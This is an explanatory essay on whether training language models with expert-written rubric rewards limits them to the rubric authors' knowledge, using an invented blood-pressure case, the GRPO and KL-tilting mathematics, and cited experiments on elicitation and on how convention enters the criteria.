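# Does training on expert rubrics limit an AI model to what the rubric authors know?

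## What a rubric reward is, and what it would mean to exceed its authors

Rubric training is a method of improving a language model on tasks that have no single correct answer, such as giving medical advice or drafting a legal memo. For each prompt, an expert or another model writes a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for scoring answers. A judge, itself a language model, decides which criteria each answer meets, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to educational measurement, where teachers mark essays against such lists.

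The method extends reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer, for example by comparing a sum with the known result or running code against tests. Wolfe's explanatory essay *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* credits that technique with much of the recent progress in reasoning models, but notes that it only works for tasks whose outcomes can be cleanly checked. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats a verifiable reward as a special case, a rubric with one criterion that a program can check. With more criteria and a judge to apply them, the same kind of training can be used in medicine or law.

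Experts write many rubrics, and they can only write down what they know. Whether a model trained on such a rubric is limited to the expert's level depends on how the reward works, who actually wrote the rubric, and what would count as exceeding that level.

### The training loop, worked through on one case

The model being trained is called the policy, and before rubric training it is called the base policy. In the medical experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, the base policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and it was trained on about 20,000 prompts with an average of 7.5 criteria each. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, sampled with enough randomness that they differed. A judge (GPT-4o-mini) scored the answers, and the algorithm used the scores to adjust the policy before the next round.

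The following case is invented, but its rubric resembles one that Gunjal and colleagues print for a patient with severe acidosis. That rubric includes facts the answer should state, a warning about overcorrection and one fixed dose of sodium bicarbonate. In the invented case, a junior doctor asks: "A 61-year-old woman's blood pressure at home has averaged 154/95 for a month. She has no other illness, takes no medicines and drinks several cups of liquorice tea a day. How should I treat her?" An experienced physician writes five criteria for grading the answer.

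| Item | Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | Names symptoms that need same-day hospital care, such as chest pain or confusion | +5 |
| Follow-up | Sets a date for measuring the blood pressure again | +3 |
| Salt | Mentions that eating less salt lowers blood pressure | +2 |
| Drug | Recommends amlodipine, 5 mg once a day, as the first treatment | +4 |
| Prohibited pair | Recommends an ACE inhibitor together with an angiotensin receptor blocker | −6 |

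The last item has a negative weight because both drug families act on the same hormone system, and taking them together raises the risk of kidney damage with little extra benefit.

The judge returns a yes or a no for each criterion. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, with one separate query to the judge per criterion and a short justification each time. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the verdicts as follows, where *w* is a criterion's weight and *g* is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds of the answer and 0 if not:

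$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

An answer earns the absolute value of the weight for each desirable thing it does and each undesirable thing it avoids. Dividing the total by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights (20 in this case) gives a score between 0 and 1.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the AI company DeepSeek sets out in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), compares each answer with the others sampled for the same prompt, by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. It then shifts the policy so that answers above the mean become more probable and answers below it less so. With four sampled answers, and a judge that makes no mistakes, the case looks like this:

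| Sampled answer | Reward | Difference from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Amlodipine, salt advice, warning signs, a date for follow-up | 1.00 | +0.25 |
| The same plan with lisinopril, an ACE inhibitor, in place of amlodipine | 0.80 | +0.05 |
| Stop the liquorice, which can raise blood pressure, and measure again in three weeks before starting any drug; warning signs included | 0.70 | −0.05 |
| "Start amlodipine 5 mg once a day," and nothing else | 0.50 | −0.25 |

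Only reward differences within the group affect the update. All four answers avoid the prohibited pair, so that item adds 0.30 to each reward, as it would for a blank answer, and has no effect. A criterion that no sampled answer meets has no effect either. *CriPO* (2026) calls such criteria "unexplored", and calls a criterion "suppressed" if the only answers that meet it have total rewards at or below the group's average. This group has neither kind, because its best answer meets every criterion. If only the bare amlodipine answer had included the salt advice, that criterion would have been suppressed, because the answer would have scored 0.60, still below the mean. According to *CriPO*, both kinds persist in practice and are too common to ignore.

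The score also has a maximum of 1.00, so an answer that gave the full amlodipine plan and spotted the liquorice would score the same as the plan alone. The answers that meet every criterion of a rubric form its passing set, and this formula gives them all the same score.

Practice varies in ways that matter less than they seem to. *CoCA* (2026) divides the points by the sum of the positive weights alone, which gives a blank page 0 and lets an answer that recommends only the prohibited pair fall to −0.43. For any one prompt, though, each formula is a straight-line rescaling of the other, so they rank answers identically, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes the remaining difference. (*CoCA* omits that division, so there the difference in scale survives.)

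A larger change is to let the judge combine the criteria into a score itself. In the version that gave Gunjal and colleagues their strongest results, the judge read all the criteria and returned a single rating from 1 to 10. Such ratings may still differ between answers that meet every criterion, because the judge may respond to merits or faults that no criterion covers.

The weights in a rubric also depend on its authors' judgement, which can be wrong. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics put more weight on the criteria that a panel considered less essential. The panel consisted of expert personas that a GPT-5.5 model generated for each task, so the result shows that human authors and simulated experts disagreed about priorities, but not which of them were right.

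### Who writes the criteria

The term "expert rubric" covers at least three ways of writing a rubric. In the most literal one, experts write every line. Chen and colleagues report that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and they list similar hand-written collections for law and finance. They also note that this method is expensive.

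Much training therefore relies on models that turn a reference answer into criteria. Gunjal and colleagues had o3-mini and GPT-4o write rubrics from reference answers, which served as "proxies for expert supervision". An expert may not have written those answers, since they say in describing one of their baselines that reference answers come from experts or from stronger language models. Models write other rubrics without any expert answer. Mahmoud and colleagues took theirs from RubricHub, which combines the output of several models and which Chen and colleagues class as automated. Wolfe likewise notes that prompt-specific rubrics are often synthetic, with some human intervention at most.

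Gunjal and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy on three kinds of rubric for HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 other prompts. It scored 34.8% with physician-written rubrics, 35.9% with machine-written rubrics that used a reference answer, and 32.0% with machine-written rubrics that did not. The one-point difference between the first two scores, from a single model, is not enough reason to prefer machine-written rubrics to physicians'. The drop without a reference answer is larger, and a different kind of test gave a consistent result. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked judges to pick the better of two answers in 1,147 pairs, and found a 27% accuracy gap between rubrics that models wrote from the instruction alone and rubrics that human annotators wrote.

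The rubric authors here are the people who write the criteria or the reference answers the criteria come from. A rubric that a model writes without human criteria or reference answers has no human author. Experiments on such rubrics can still show how a policy responds to a list of criteria, but they provide little evidence about whether it has exceeded a human expert, since no human expert's knowledge determined the criteria.

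### Three bars

"Better than the authors" can mean several things, and they differ greatly in difficulty.

An answer clears the single-author bar if it is better than one author would write. The physician in the example overlooked the liquorice. A colleague who had once seen such a patient might have caught it, and so might a policy trained on many case reports. An answer that contains the whole plan and the liquorice warning clears this bar. A merely thorough answer may also clear it, since a busy doctor replying to a colleague could easily leave out two items from their own list.

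An answer clears the pooled-knowledge bar if it is better than anything the authors could write by combining what they know. A rubric usually contains less than that combined knowledge. In the protocol of Zhang and colleagues, two annotators work independently and a senior reviewer merges their lists, keeping only consensus criteria, so a point that occurred to one annotator can drop out. An answer that clears the bar has to contain something none of the authors would have reached even in discussion, such as a schedule of tests that separates the effect of the liquorice from an underlying illness faster than any schedule they could have devised. The authors can still see that the answer is better once they read it, much as a mathematician can check a proof they could not have found.

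An answer clears the recognition bar if the rubric's authors would not recognise its merit even after reading it. Suppose an answer advised against amlodipine for this patient on grounds that no physician yet accepts, and the advice was right. The authors would mark it down, and a benchmark that scores answers against physicians' criteria would count it as a mistake. Only patient outcomes could show that the advice was right.

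### Two readings of a criterion

On the necessary-condition reading, a criterion states something that any good answer must do. Zhang and colleagues define rubrics this way, as "a set of essential conditions that a high-quality response must satisfy", and expressly not as an exhaustive checklist. The rubric authors' own answer is then one of many that can pass. Better answers can pass too, and the policy loses no reward by finding them.

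On the target reading, a rubric's criteria together describe the answer its authors would have given, and each point the policy gains brings it closer to that answer. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gave a rubric-writing model instructions of this kind, telling it to think of every element that would "create a perfect response" and to cover "all aspects of an ideal response". An answer that is good in some other way loses points for being different, a risk that *Rubricon* (2026) acknowledges where criteria come from comparison with one expert's answer.

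Some of the five items in the example fit one of the two readings better than the other. The warning-signs item easily fits the necessary-condition reading, because it is hard to think of an excellent reply to the junior doctor that leaves out when to send the patient to hospital, and the item leaves the wording and the choice of symptoms open. The follow-up item is similar, since any sensible date satisfies it. The prohibition rules out one bad option and restricts nothing else. It could limit a policy only if the authors were wrong about the drug pair, a case that falls under the recognition bar.

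The salt item is harder to classify. It is a presence-based criterion, which rewards an answer for containing something, and a single sentence satisfies it. Including that sentence would not make any answer worse than the physician's, which fits the necessary-condition reading. But a good answer might omit it, for instance to keep the junior doctor's attention on the liquorice, and a rubric with thirty such items would nearly outline the reply its author had in mind.

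The drug item fits the target reading best. Many doctors would start this patient on lisinopril, and some would start no drug until she had stopped drinking the liquorice tea. Both answers would lose 4 points out of 20. Aich and colleagues call a criterion "rigid" when it requires one method although several other reasonable ones would satisfy the prompt. Much of the problem here is the wording. If the physician had written "recommends an accepted first drug and gives a reason for the choice", lisinopril would pass, but the answer that stops the tea first would still lose the points.

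## The case that criteria are necessary conditions

The necessary-condition reading is most plausible when the rubric authors keep their own answer out of the criteria. The annotation rules for RubricBench come close to this. Zhang and colleagues had annotators write every item from the instruction alone, before seeing any candidate answer, and excluded criteria that depend on features of a particular response. Most prompts ended up with four to six checks. In one of their examples, a request for a walking tour for elderly people, annotators can infer that the tour needs rest breaks and accessible routes, though the instruction mentions neither. These two criteria exclude bad tours but leave the route open, and a guide who knows the city far better than the annotators would plan for both.

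If every criterion were like these, the authors' answers would pass, and so would better ones. Whether training then favours, ignores or suppresses the better answers depends on how it treats answers that earn the same reward. There is an exact result for an idealised version of the training.

### What the reward does to the policy's own answers

The idealised version adds a penalty for drifting away from the base policy. For a given prompt, let $p_0(y)$ be the probability that the base policy gives answer $y$, let $q(y)$ be the probability after training, and let $R(y)$ be the reward. Training looks for the $q$ that maximises

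$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[R(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0)$$

The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(q/p_0)$ over the new policy's answers. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they move apart. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much extra reward the policy must earn to justify a given amount of drift. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, derive the solution, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, apply the same formula to rubric rewards:

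$$q^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the formula is known as exponential tilting. Taking logarithms, solving for $R$ and substituting the result into the objective gives $\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*)$. The first term does not depend on $q$, and the second is negative unless $q$ equals $q^*$, so $q^*$ maximizes the objective.

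For any two answers $a$ and $b$, the formula gives

$$\log\frac{q^*(a)}{q^*(b)}=\log\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)}+\frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\beta}$$

If both answers earn the same reward, the last term is zero and their relative odds don't change. So when the reward is simply pass or fail, training moves probability from failing answers to passing ones and leaves the proportions among the passing ones unchanged. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) shows that as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the result becomes a pure filter, which removes the failing answers and keeps the base policy's relative probabilities for the rest. Of all policies that always pass, this filter is the closest to the base policy. The rubric authors' own answer has no special place in this calculation, and its probability after training depends on how likely the base policy was to give it.

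An example shows how the policy can end up giving better answers than the rubric authors would. Suppose the base policy gives three kinds of answers to a prompt. Conventional answers have a quality of 6 out of 10, the same as the authors' own answers. Better answers have a quality of 9, and flawed ones have a quality of 3. Only the flawed answers fail the rubric, and $\beta$ is about 0.33, so passing multiplies an answer's weight by 20.

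| Kind of answer | Quality | Share before | Weight after multiplying | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 6 | 30% | 30 × 20 = 600 | 70% |
| Better | 9 | 10% | 10 × 20 = 200 | 23% |
| Flawed | 3 | 60% | 60 × 1 = 60 | 7% |

Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights, 860, gives the final shares. Mean quality rises from 4.5 to about 6.5, above the rubric authors' level, even though no criterion distinguishes a better answer from a conventional one. The ratio of conventional to better answers remains three to one after training.

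All of the improvement comes from removing mistakes. The base policy could already produce answers of quality 9, so training has raised its typical answer but not its best. As the penalty weakens, the shares approach 75% conventional and 25% better answers, for a mean quality of 6.75, and the same rubric cannot raise the mean further.

The result depends heavily on the base policy. If only 1% of its answers were better and 39% were conventional, the same training would give a mean of about 5.9, and even a perfect filter would give only about 6.1. So the argument shows that the authors' level is not a limit in itself, provided that the better answers pass and the base policy gives them often enough. It does not show that rubric training usually produces models better than the authors.

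### What the idealisation omits

Real rubrics give partial credit. The formula still applies, and any two answers with equal scores keep their relative odds, but an answer that meets more criteria becomes more likely relative to one that meets fewer. Better answers therefore keep their odds relative to conventional ones only if they score as well, and they will not where a criterion records the rubric authors' own preference, as the amlodipine item did.

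The penalty is often missing too. Kruszewski and colleagues note that some groups set $\beta$ to zero, as they do by default in their own experiments. Where there is a penalty, it can be very small. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) used $\beta=0.01$, at which the formula would multiply the odds of a passing answer over a failing one by $e^{100}$. With no penalty, the objective no longer has a single solution, because a policy that gives only conventional answers and one that gives only better answers both earn the maximum reward. Which of them training reaches depends on the details of the optimisation.

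In practice, training tends to narrow the range of answers. Kruszewski and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a system that checks each proof automatically, so no judge could distort the reward. Without a penalty, GRPO made the model much more likely to succeed on its first attempt, but the untrained model solved more problems when each had 16 attempts per problem. Many problems became easy for the GRPO model, while it failed all 16 attempts at some that the untrained model had sometimes solved. On one problem examined closely, it wrote 16 identical proofs. With a strong penalty ($\beta=0.1$), GRPO improved on fewer problems, but only three became unsolvable within 16 attempts. The study tested one model on one kind of task, and formal proofs are very different from medical advice, but it shows that a model can lose valid answers even when the reward treats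 all valid answers alike.

Limited sampling is part of the explanation. In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) analyse a simplified case in which only the passing answers that happen to appear in a sample earn a reward. They prove that, of two correct answers, the one that the base policy was already more likely to give is more likely to be reinforced. They also prove that if every correct answer is known, each one's probability rises in proportion to its starting value, and they count this as a second bias. In the worked example, this second effect raises conventional answers by 40 points and better ones by 13, which leaves the ratio at three to one, so only the sampling effect changes the odds.

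That effect can be large. If 10% of answers are better, a group of 16 contains none of them about 18% of the time. If 1% are better, it contains none about 85% of the time. If the better answers in the worked example were never sampled, and so were treated as failures, the final shares would be about 90% conventional, 1% better and 9% flawed, and mean quality would be 5.8, below the rubric authors' level. Real training draws new samples in every round, so one unlucky group does less harm. But the error always works against rare answers, so if the better answers are rare, training can push the policy towards conventional answers even if no criterion favours them.

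Even when the idealisation holds, the reward does not push a policy to improve once its answers pass. Zhang, Wang and colleagues point out that rubrics can easily give excellent and merely great answers the same score. In a theoretical analysis, they find that errors in ranking the best answers do the most damage, and that a reward that correctly orders roughly the top tenth gets close to the best possible result. They therefore had GPT-4.1 compare pairs of strong answers from other models and write new criteria to distinguish them. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on health prompts and compared its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. The trained model won 21.7% of comparisons with the initial rubrics and 34.4% with rubrics refined using four varied pairs of strong answers. Its HealthBench score rose from 0.300 to 0.351.

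GPT-4.1 wrote the criteria and also picked the winners, which may inflate the win rates. The refinement also relied on answers from stronger models, so it shows how to bring a small model closer to a level that other models have already reached. Training a policy to surpass the best available answers would need a person or model that can identify what makes one excellent answer better than another.

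### Where knowledge beyond the authors' would come from

On this reading, the extra knowledge comes from pretraining, when the model learns from a huge body of text, and the rubric helps to bring it out. Li and Liu call this capability elicitation, which makes a model more likely to do what it could already do, and contrast it with capability creation, which extends what the model can do at all. Their test is whether the model could have produced the behaviour within a practical budget of sampling and search. Some behaviours appear in almost every sample, some are rare but appear if the model tries many times, and some require a series of unlikely steps that ordinary sampling hardly ever completes. Rubric training can make the second kind common, but it is much less likely to reach the third unless it adds something such as tools, search or new information.

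In the liquorice case, a model whose pretraining data described such patients might mention the tea in one answer out of ten, but often leave out when the patient needs hospital care. Training on the warning-signs and follow-up criteria corrects this omission. It need not make the model mention the liquorice more often, but the answers that do mention it will now also contain the rest of a sound plan. Mentions could become more common if the model tends to spot the liquorice when it works through the case carefully, because careful answers probably also meet more of the criteria.

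Partial credit can take elicitation further than the pass-or-fail calculation suggests. Suppose a policy meets each of ten independent criteria half the time. It meets all ten in about one answer in a thousand, so a group of 16 answers will almost never include one that meets them all. Under partial credit, an answer that meets seven criteria scores higher than one that meets four, so training can raise the rate for each criterion until answers that meet all ten are common. Such answers may well clear the single-author bar.

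This has limits, however. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) trained three small language models on synthetic tasks that require combining several skills. Models that could do each step reliably still failed to improve when no complete solution appeared during training. After a modest amount of direct teaching in how to combine the steps, enough to make complete solutions possible, reinforcement learning produced large gains. Similarly, a rubric cannot reward a policy for connecting liquorice with blood pressure if none of its sampled answers make that connection, even if the policy has learned about both.

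The elicitation argument therefore replaces the limit of what the rubric authors know with the limit of what the base policy can reach. For a model trained on most published medicine, the second limit may be well beyond what a handful of authors know, even after they pool their knowledge. The argument does not extend to the recognition bar.

### Why judging can be easier than producing

The necessary-condition reading also assumes that people can set standards for answers they could not have written themselves. There are good reasons to think they often can. *The Future of Facts* (2026) likens judging an answer to picking a name from a list, and producing one to remembering the name unaided. It also cites the computer science conjecture that P ≠ NP, which implies that solutions to some problems are much easier to check than to find. An example is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks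 for a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. Following a proposed route is enough to check it, but finding one may require an enormous search.

The same gap can exist within a language model. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) considers models that score answers using their own output probabilities. It proves that such a model can become a perfect verifier while its chance of producing a correct answer grows by no more than a constant factor.

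In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) had a model write several short stories for the same prompt, compare them in pairs and choose the best. GPT-5.2 then compared the chosen story with the model's other stories for that prompt. The chosen stories won more than half of these comparisons even when the model had only two to choose from. Their advantage grew with the number of stories, and was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model than for a 4-billion-parameter one. So the models could recognise stories that were better than the ones they typically wrote.

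Motwani and colleagues then used this ability as a training signal. A frozen copy of the base policy compared answers in pairs on one criterion at a time. They added a new criterion every 100 steps and gave the newest criterion half of the total weight. Human readers preferred the trained model's stories to the base model's 70.5% of the time. In a separate test judged by GPT-5.2, the trained model beat the base model in 73.9% of comparisons. A model trained on a fixed rubric did so in 57.5%, and its progress levelled off early. The policy improved well beyond its starting point even though the frozen judge wrote no better than the base model, which supports the claim that a judge's own writing ability need not limit the policy it trains. The comparison with the base model doesn't show whether the trained model wrote better than a human expert.

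A physician can use the same gap when writing a rubric. Suppose the criterion for the woman with high blood pressure read "looks for a reversible cause before starting long-term treatment". A physician who had forgotten about liquorice could still write it, and an answer that identified liquorice as the cause would pass. This works only if the judge knows that liquorice can raise blood pressure, or at least accepts a good explanation of why it does.

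In several cases, judging is no easier than producing. One is when rubric authors write the criteria before they see the answers, as they usually do. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) points out that applying a standard to a given answer is a judgement, while writing the standard means producing something from scratch. It studies models that write lists of acceptable answers, and finds that they silently leave out valid ones. An expert who sees the liquorice answer may recognise at once that it is good, but that does not help if the rubric is already finished and gives it no credit.

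Rubric authors can partly avoid this by reading sample answers first. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) had them read several model responses and restate what the user wanted before writing any criteria. Zhang and colleagues forbade reading answers first in RubricBench, to keep features of particular answers out of the criteria. Authors who read the answers may discover valid approaches they had not thought of, but they may also write criteria that merely describe the answers they happened to see.

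Judging an answer can also be harder than producing one when many answers are correct. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives the example of networks with different structures. Writing down two is easy because almost any two will do, but deciding whether two arbitrary networks differ in structure can be hard. Open-ended questions often have many good answers, and a judge may struggle to tell a sound but unusual treatment plan from a subtly dangerous one.

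Finally, the judge may be too weak. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) measures how often a model produces a correct answer in at least one of several attempts but the verifier fails to select it. In rubric training, such an error would give a good answer a low reward and make the model less likely to produce it.

### Evidence that training carries over beyond the rubrics

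If rubric training only taught a policy to repeat the points on its rubrics, it should help little on tasks the rubrics never covered. Two experiments found gains on such tasks.

Bhattarai and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B to turn roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents into questions, each with a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, received only the question, so it had to answer from what it had learned and could not copy from the source passage. The judge, GPT-OSS-20B, received the question, the passage and the rubric.

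On held-out questions of the same kind, the base model earned 26.1% of the available reward. A version trained by supervised learning on question–answer pairs earned 41.8%, and the version trained on rubric rewards earned 71.7%. The rubric-trained model also improved on four benchmarks that did not come from the documents, which matters more for the question of transfer.

| Benchmark | Content | Base model | After rubric training |
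|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics word problems | 84.53% | 85.44% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 50.06% | 52.88% |
| GPQA Main | Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 25.22% | 33.93% |
| GPQA Diamond | A harder subset of GPQA Main | 24.24% | 32.32% |

The gains in mathematics are small. The GPQA gains are larger, but the base model scored no better than chance on the four-option questions. The improvement fits the elicitation argument, since the model may have had relevant knowledge that it wasn't using. It may also have become better at working through a question and giving its answer in the expected form. The two GPQA results are not independent, because the Diamond questions are part of the Main set.

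Bhattarai and colleagues report a single training run without confidence intervals. They acknowledge that the policy may have learned the judge's tendencies, since they used the same judge for training and testing. The shared judge affects the 71.7% result more than the external benchmarks, which have fixed answers. They tested the supervised version only on the held-out questions, so the external results do not show whether training with rubric rewards transfers better than supervised training on the same material.

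Mehta and colleagues used rubrics written by human experts, so their experiment is closer to the main question. They work at Surge AI, which sells expert-written data for training AI models, so they have a commercial interest in the result. Their ComplexConstraints training set has 1,000 prompts, mostly realistic office tasks such as business writing and scheduling, each with 10 to 40 criteria. For each prompt, an expert wrote a reference response, the criteria were written against it, and a second expert reviewed the work. They trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 of the prompts, with GPT-5-mini as the judge and the fraction of criteria met as the reward.

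On the remaining prompts, the share of criteria that the policy met rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, almost the same as an untrained Qwen3 model about 60 times its size (73.9%). Its pass rate also rose on two external benchmarks, from 28.2% to 36.6% on AdvancedIF, which tests complex instructions, and from 41.1% to 51.2% on MultiChallenge, which tests long conversations. The largest gain, from 23.6% to 45.7%, was in remembering earlier instructions over several turns, although every training prompt had only one turn.

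In an example from Surge AI's own account of the work, a user starts a conversation by asking for replies of no more than three sentences, and eight turns later asks for step-by-step instructions for photographing the Milky Way. The base model wrote five sentences in all four of its attempts, and the trained model kept to three each time. Mehta and colleagues suggest that tracking many requirements in one prompt draws on the same skill as tracking them over a conversation, but they have not tested this explanation.

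These results come from one training run with one random seed. The paper describes AdvancedIF as independently designed, with different rubric authors, but Surge AI says it helped Meta build it. The MultiChallenge result doesn't have this problem, and its gain is at least as large. In a separate experiment, Mehta and colleagues report that training a much larger model, GLM 4.6, with rubric rewards on simulated customer-support work raised its scores on three outside tests of tool use by 4.5 to 7.4 percentage points.

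Both experiments count against the simplest version of the target reading, in which a policy learns only to reproduce the points its rubric authors listed. Training on the criteria changed how the policies behaved on tasks that no criterion described. But a policy could improve on every test in these experiments and remain well below the experts who wrote its rubrics. Any careful expert can keep replies to three sentences, and the small model's 73.4% looks impressive only beside another model. ComplexConstraints uses criteria written against its own reference responses, which would presumably meet nearly all of them. The four benchmarks in the other experiment have answers that people already know, and the trained model still got about two-thirds of the GPQA questions wrong.

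## The case that criteria pull answers toward convention

The reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that language models mostly learn from human "prejudgement". An expert rates what a model proposes, such as health advice or a scientific experiment, before anyone knows how it would turn out. They say this usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the model "cannot discover better strategies that are underappreciated by the human rater".

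They would replace the rating with a grounded reward, a signal from the consequences of an action. For the woman who drinks liquorice tea, the signal could be her blood pressure a month after she followed the advice. A person can also supply a grounded reward, such as by reporting whether a cake tasted good, but judging the recipe in advance creates the ceiling. One of their examples is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and found strategies that changed how people play. They also imagine an agent trained 300 years ago on the reasoning and expert answers of its day. It might have explained physical problems in Newtonian terms, and only contact with the real world could have taken it further.

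Silver and Sutton support this argument with historical examples, not experiments. A rater who sees that the liquorice answer is good will reward it, even if they had never thought of the idea. The ceiling Silver and Sutton describe is therefore the recognition bar, and a model could still clear the single-author and pooled-knowledge bars. Their argument is also about experts judging a model's actions, not about rubrics.

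A rubric may be stricter than a rater, because its criteria are fixed, while a rater can recognize a good answer they didn't expect. The answer that stops the tea first loses 6 of the 20 points, even if the physician would see its merit on reading it. While building RubricBench, Zhang and colleagues tested the finished rubrics on some answers from models. Such a test can expose a criterion that fails every good answer in the sample, but not one that fails a good answer missing from the sample.

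Fixed criteria can also be more lenient than a rater. A physician who distrusted correct but unusual advice would mark it down, but the advice would lose no points under a rubric that did not mention the subject. So fixed criteria limit how good a model's answers can get only where a better answer fails one of them.

### When better answers fail one item

The earlier worked example assumed that better answers meet every criterion. Suppose instead that they fail one item worth 20% of the score, just as an answer recommending lisinopril fails the amlodipine item. The base policy is unchanged. Conventional answers now earn 1.0, better ones 0.8 and flawed ones 0.

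The tilting formula multiplies each answer's probability by an amount that depends on its reward. If full marks multiply it by 20, a reward of 0.8 multiplies it by $20^{0.8}$, or about 11. With a weaker penalty for drifting from the base policy, full marks might multiply it by 1,000, and a reward of 0.8 would then multiply it by about 251.

| Kind of answer | Quality | Reward | Share before | Share after, full marks × 20 | Share after, full marks × 1,000 | Share in the limit |
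|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 6 | 1.0 | 30% | 78% | 92% | 100% |
| Better | 9 | 0.8 | 10% | 14% | 8% | 0% |
| Flawed | 3 | 0 | 60% | 8% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Mean quality | | | 4.5 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.0 |

The share of better answers first rises and then falls, because an answer's share grows only while its reward is above the average for the policy's answers. That average starts at 0.38, well below the better answers' reward of 0.8. When full marks multiply probability by 8, the average reaches 0.8 and the share of better answers peaks at 15%. Further optimisation drives that share toward zero. GRPO behaves similarly because it compares each answer with the mean of its group.

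Mean quality is about 6.2 in both middle columns because having fewer flawed answers makes up for having fewer better ones. A benchmark that reported only average quality would therefore not show that the policy had become much less likely to produce its best work. In the limit, the policy gives only conventional answers, and its quality exactly matches that of the rubric authors.

Whether the rubric authors' level caps the model's thus depends on whether better answers fail an item and on how hard training optimises the policy. At the penalty coefficient of 0.01 that Bhattarai and colleagues used, the formula would make the odds of a better answer over a conventional one about 485 million times lower. Real training stops after a limited number of steps, well short of that figure, so actual policies will fall between the columns.

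The example also assumes that conventional answers never lose a point, but early in training they often would. A conventional answer that left out both the follow-up date and the salt advice would lose 5 of the 20 points and score below a better answer that lost 4. But the policy can learn to add a date and a sentence about salt, whereas the better answer can recover its 4 points only by recommending amlodipine, which would remove what made it better.

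### How convention enters the criteria

Rubric authors rarely intend to require their own answer, but it gets into the criteria through the way they, or the models they use, write the list.

Gunjal and colleagues print the reference answer behind the acidosis rubric mentioned earlier, so readers can trace one criterion to its source. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man should receive in the first four hours. According to the reference answer, full correction would take 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of dose), but standard practice is to correct only partially at first, so he should receive about 150 mEq. The rubric makes "about 150 mEq" an essential criterion with the highest weight, 5 out of 22 positive points. Another criterion requires showing the multiplication that leads to 780. A clinician who argued for a different cautious dose would lose roughly a fifth of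 the score, about as much as the better answers lost in the example above.

Whoever wrote the reference answer chose 150 mEq as a matter of judgement, and the rubric made it a fact to check. The rubric also has looser items, such as one that requires the answer to explain why only a partial correction is given at first. Many different plans could satisfy that item.

In a chemistry example, the convention comes from o3-mini, the model that wrote the rubric. The one-sentence reference answer is that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. One of the rubric's seven items repeats that sentence, and the other six draw on the question and on o3-mini's criteria for a good explanation. So even when a human expert supplies the reference answer, a large part of the rubric can reflect a language model's version of a normal answer.

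*QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) builds the gap between a teacher model's answer and the policy's answer into the reward. Because a question like "explain machine learning" has too many good answers to list, the method first rewrites each open question as a specific scenario with a "determinate core answer", taken from the answers of four strong teacher models. A model then writes the rubric by comparing a teacher's answer with the policy's and looking for content that only the teacher included. It also notes what the two answers share and any constraints stated in the question. No step produces a criterion for content that only the policy included. The rubric stays fixed throughout training.

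Rubric authors have a good reason to prefer narrow criteria, since making a criterion easier to judge often makes it narrower. A criterion such as "explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding" contains all the knowledge the judge needs. "Gives a scientifically accurate explanation of why water expands when freezing" leaves the judge to decide what is accurate, and a weak judge may get it wrong. But an answer that correctly described the open structure of the ice crystal without naming hydrogen bonds would pass the second criterion and could fail the first.

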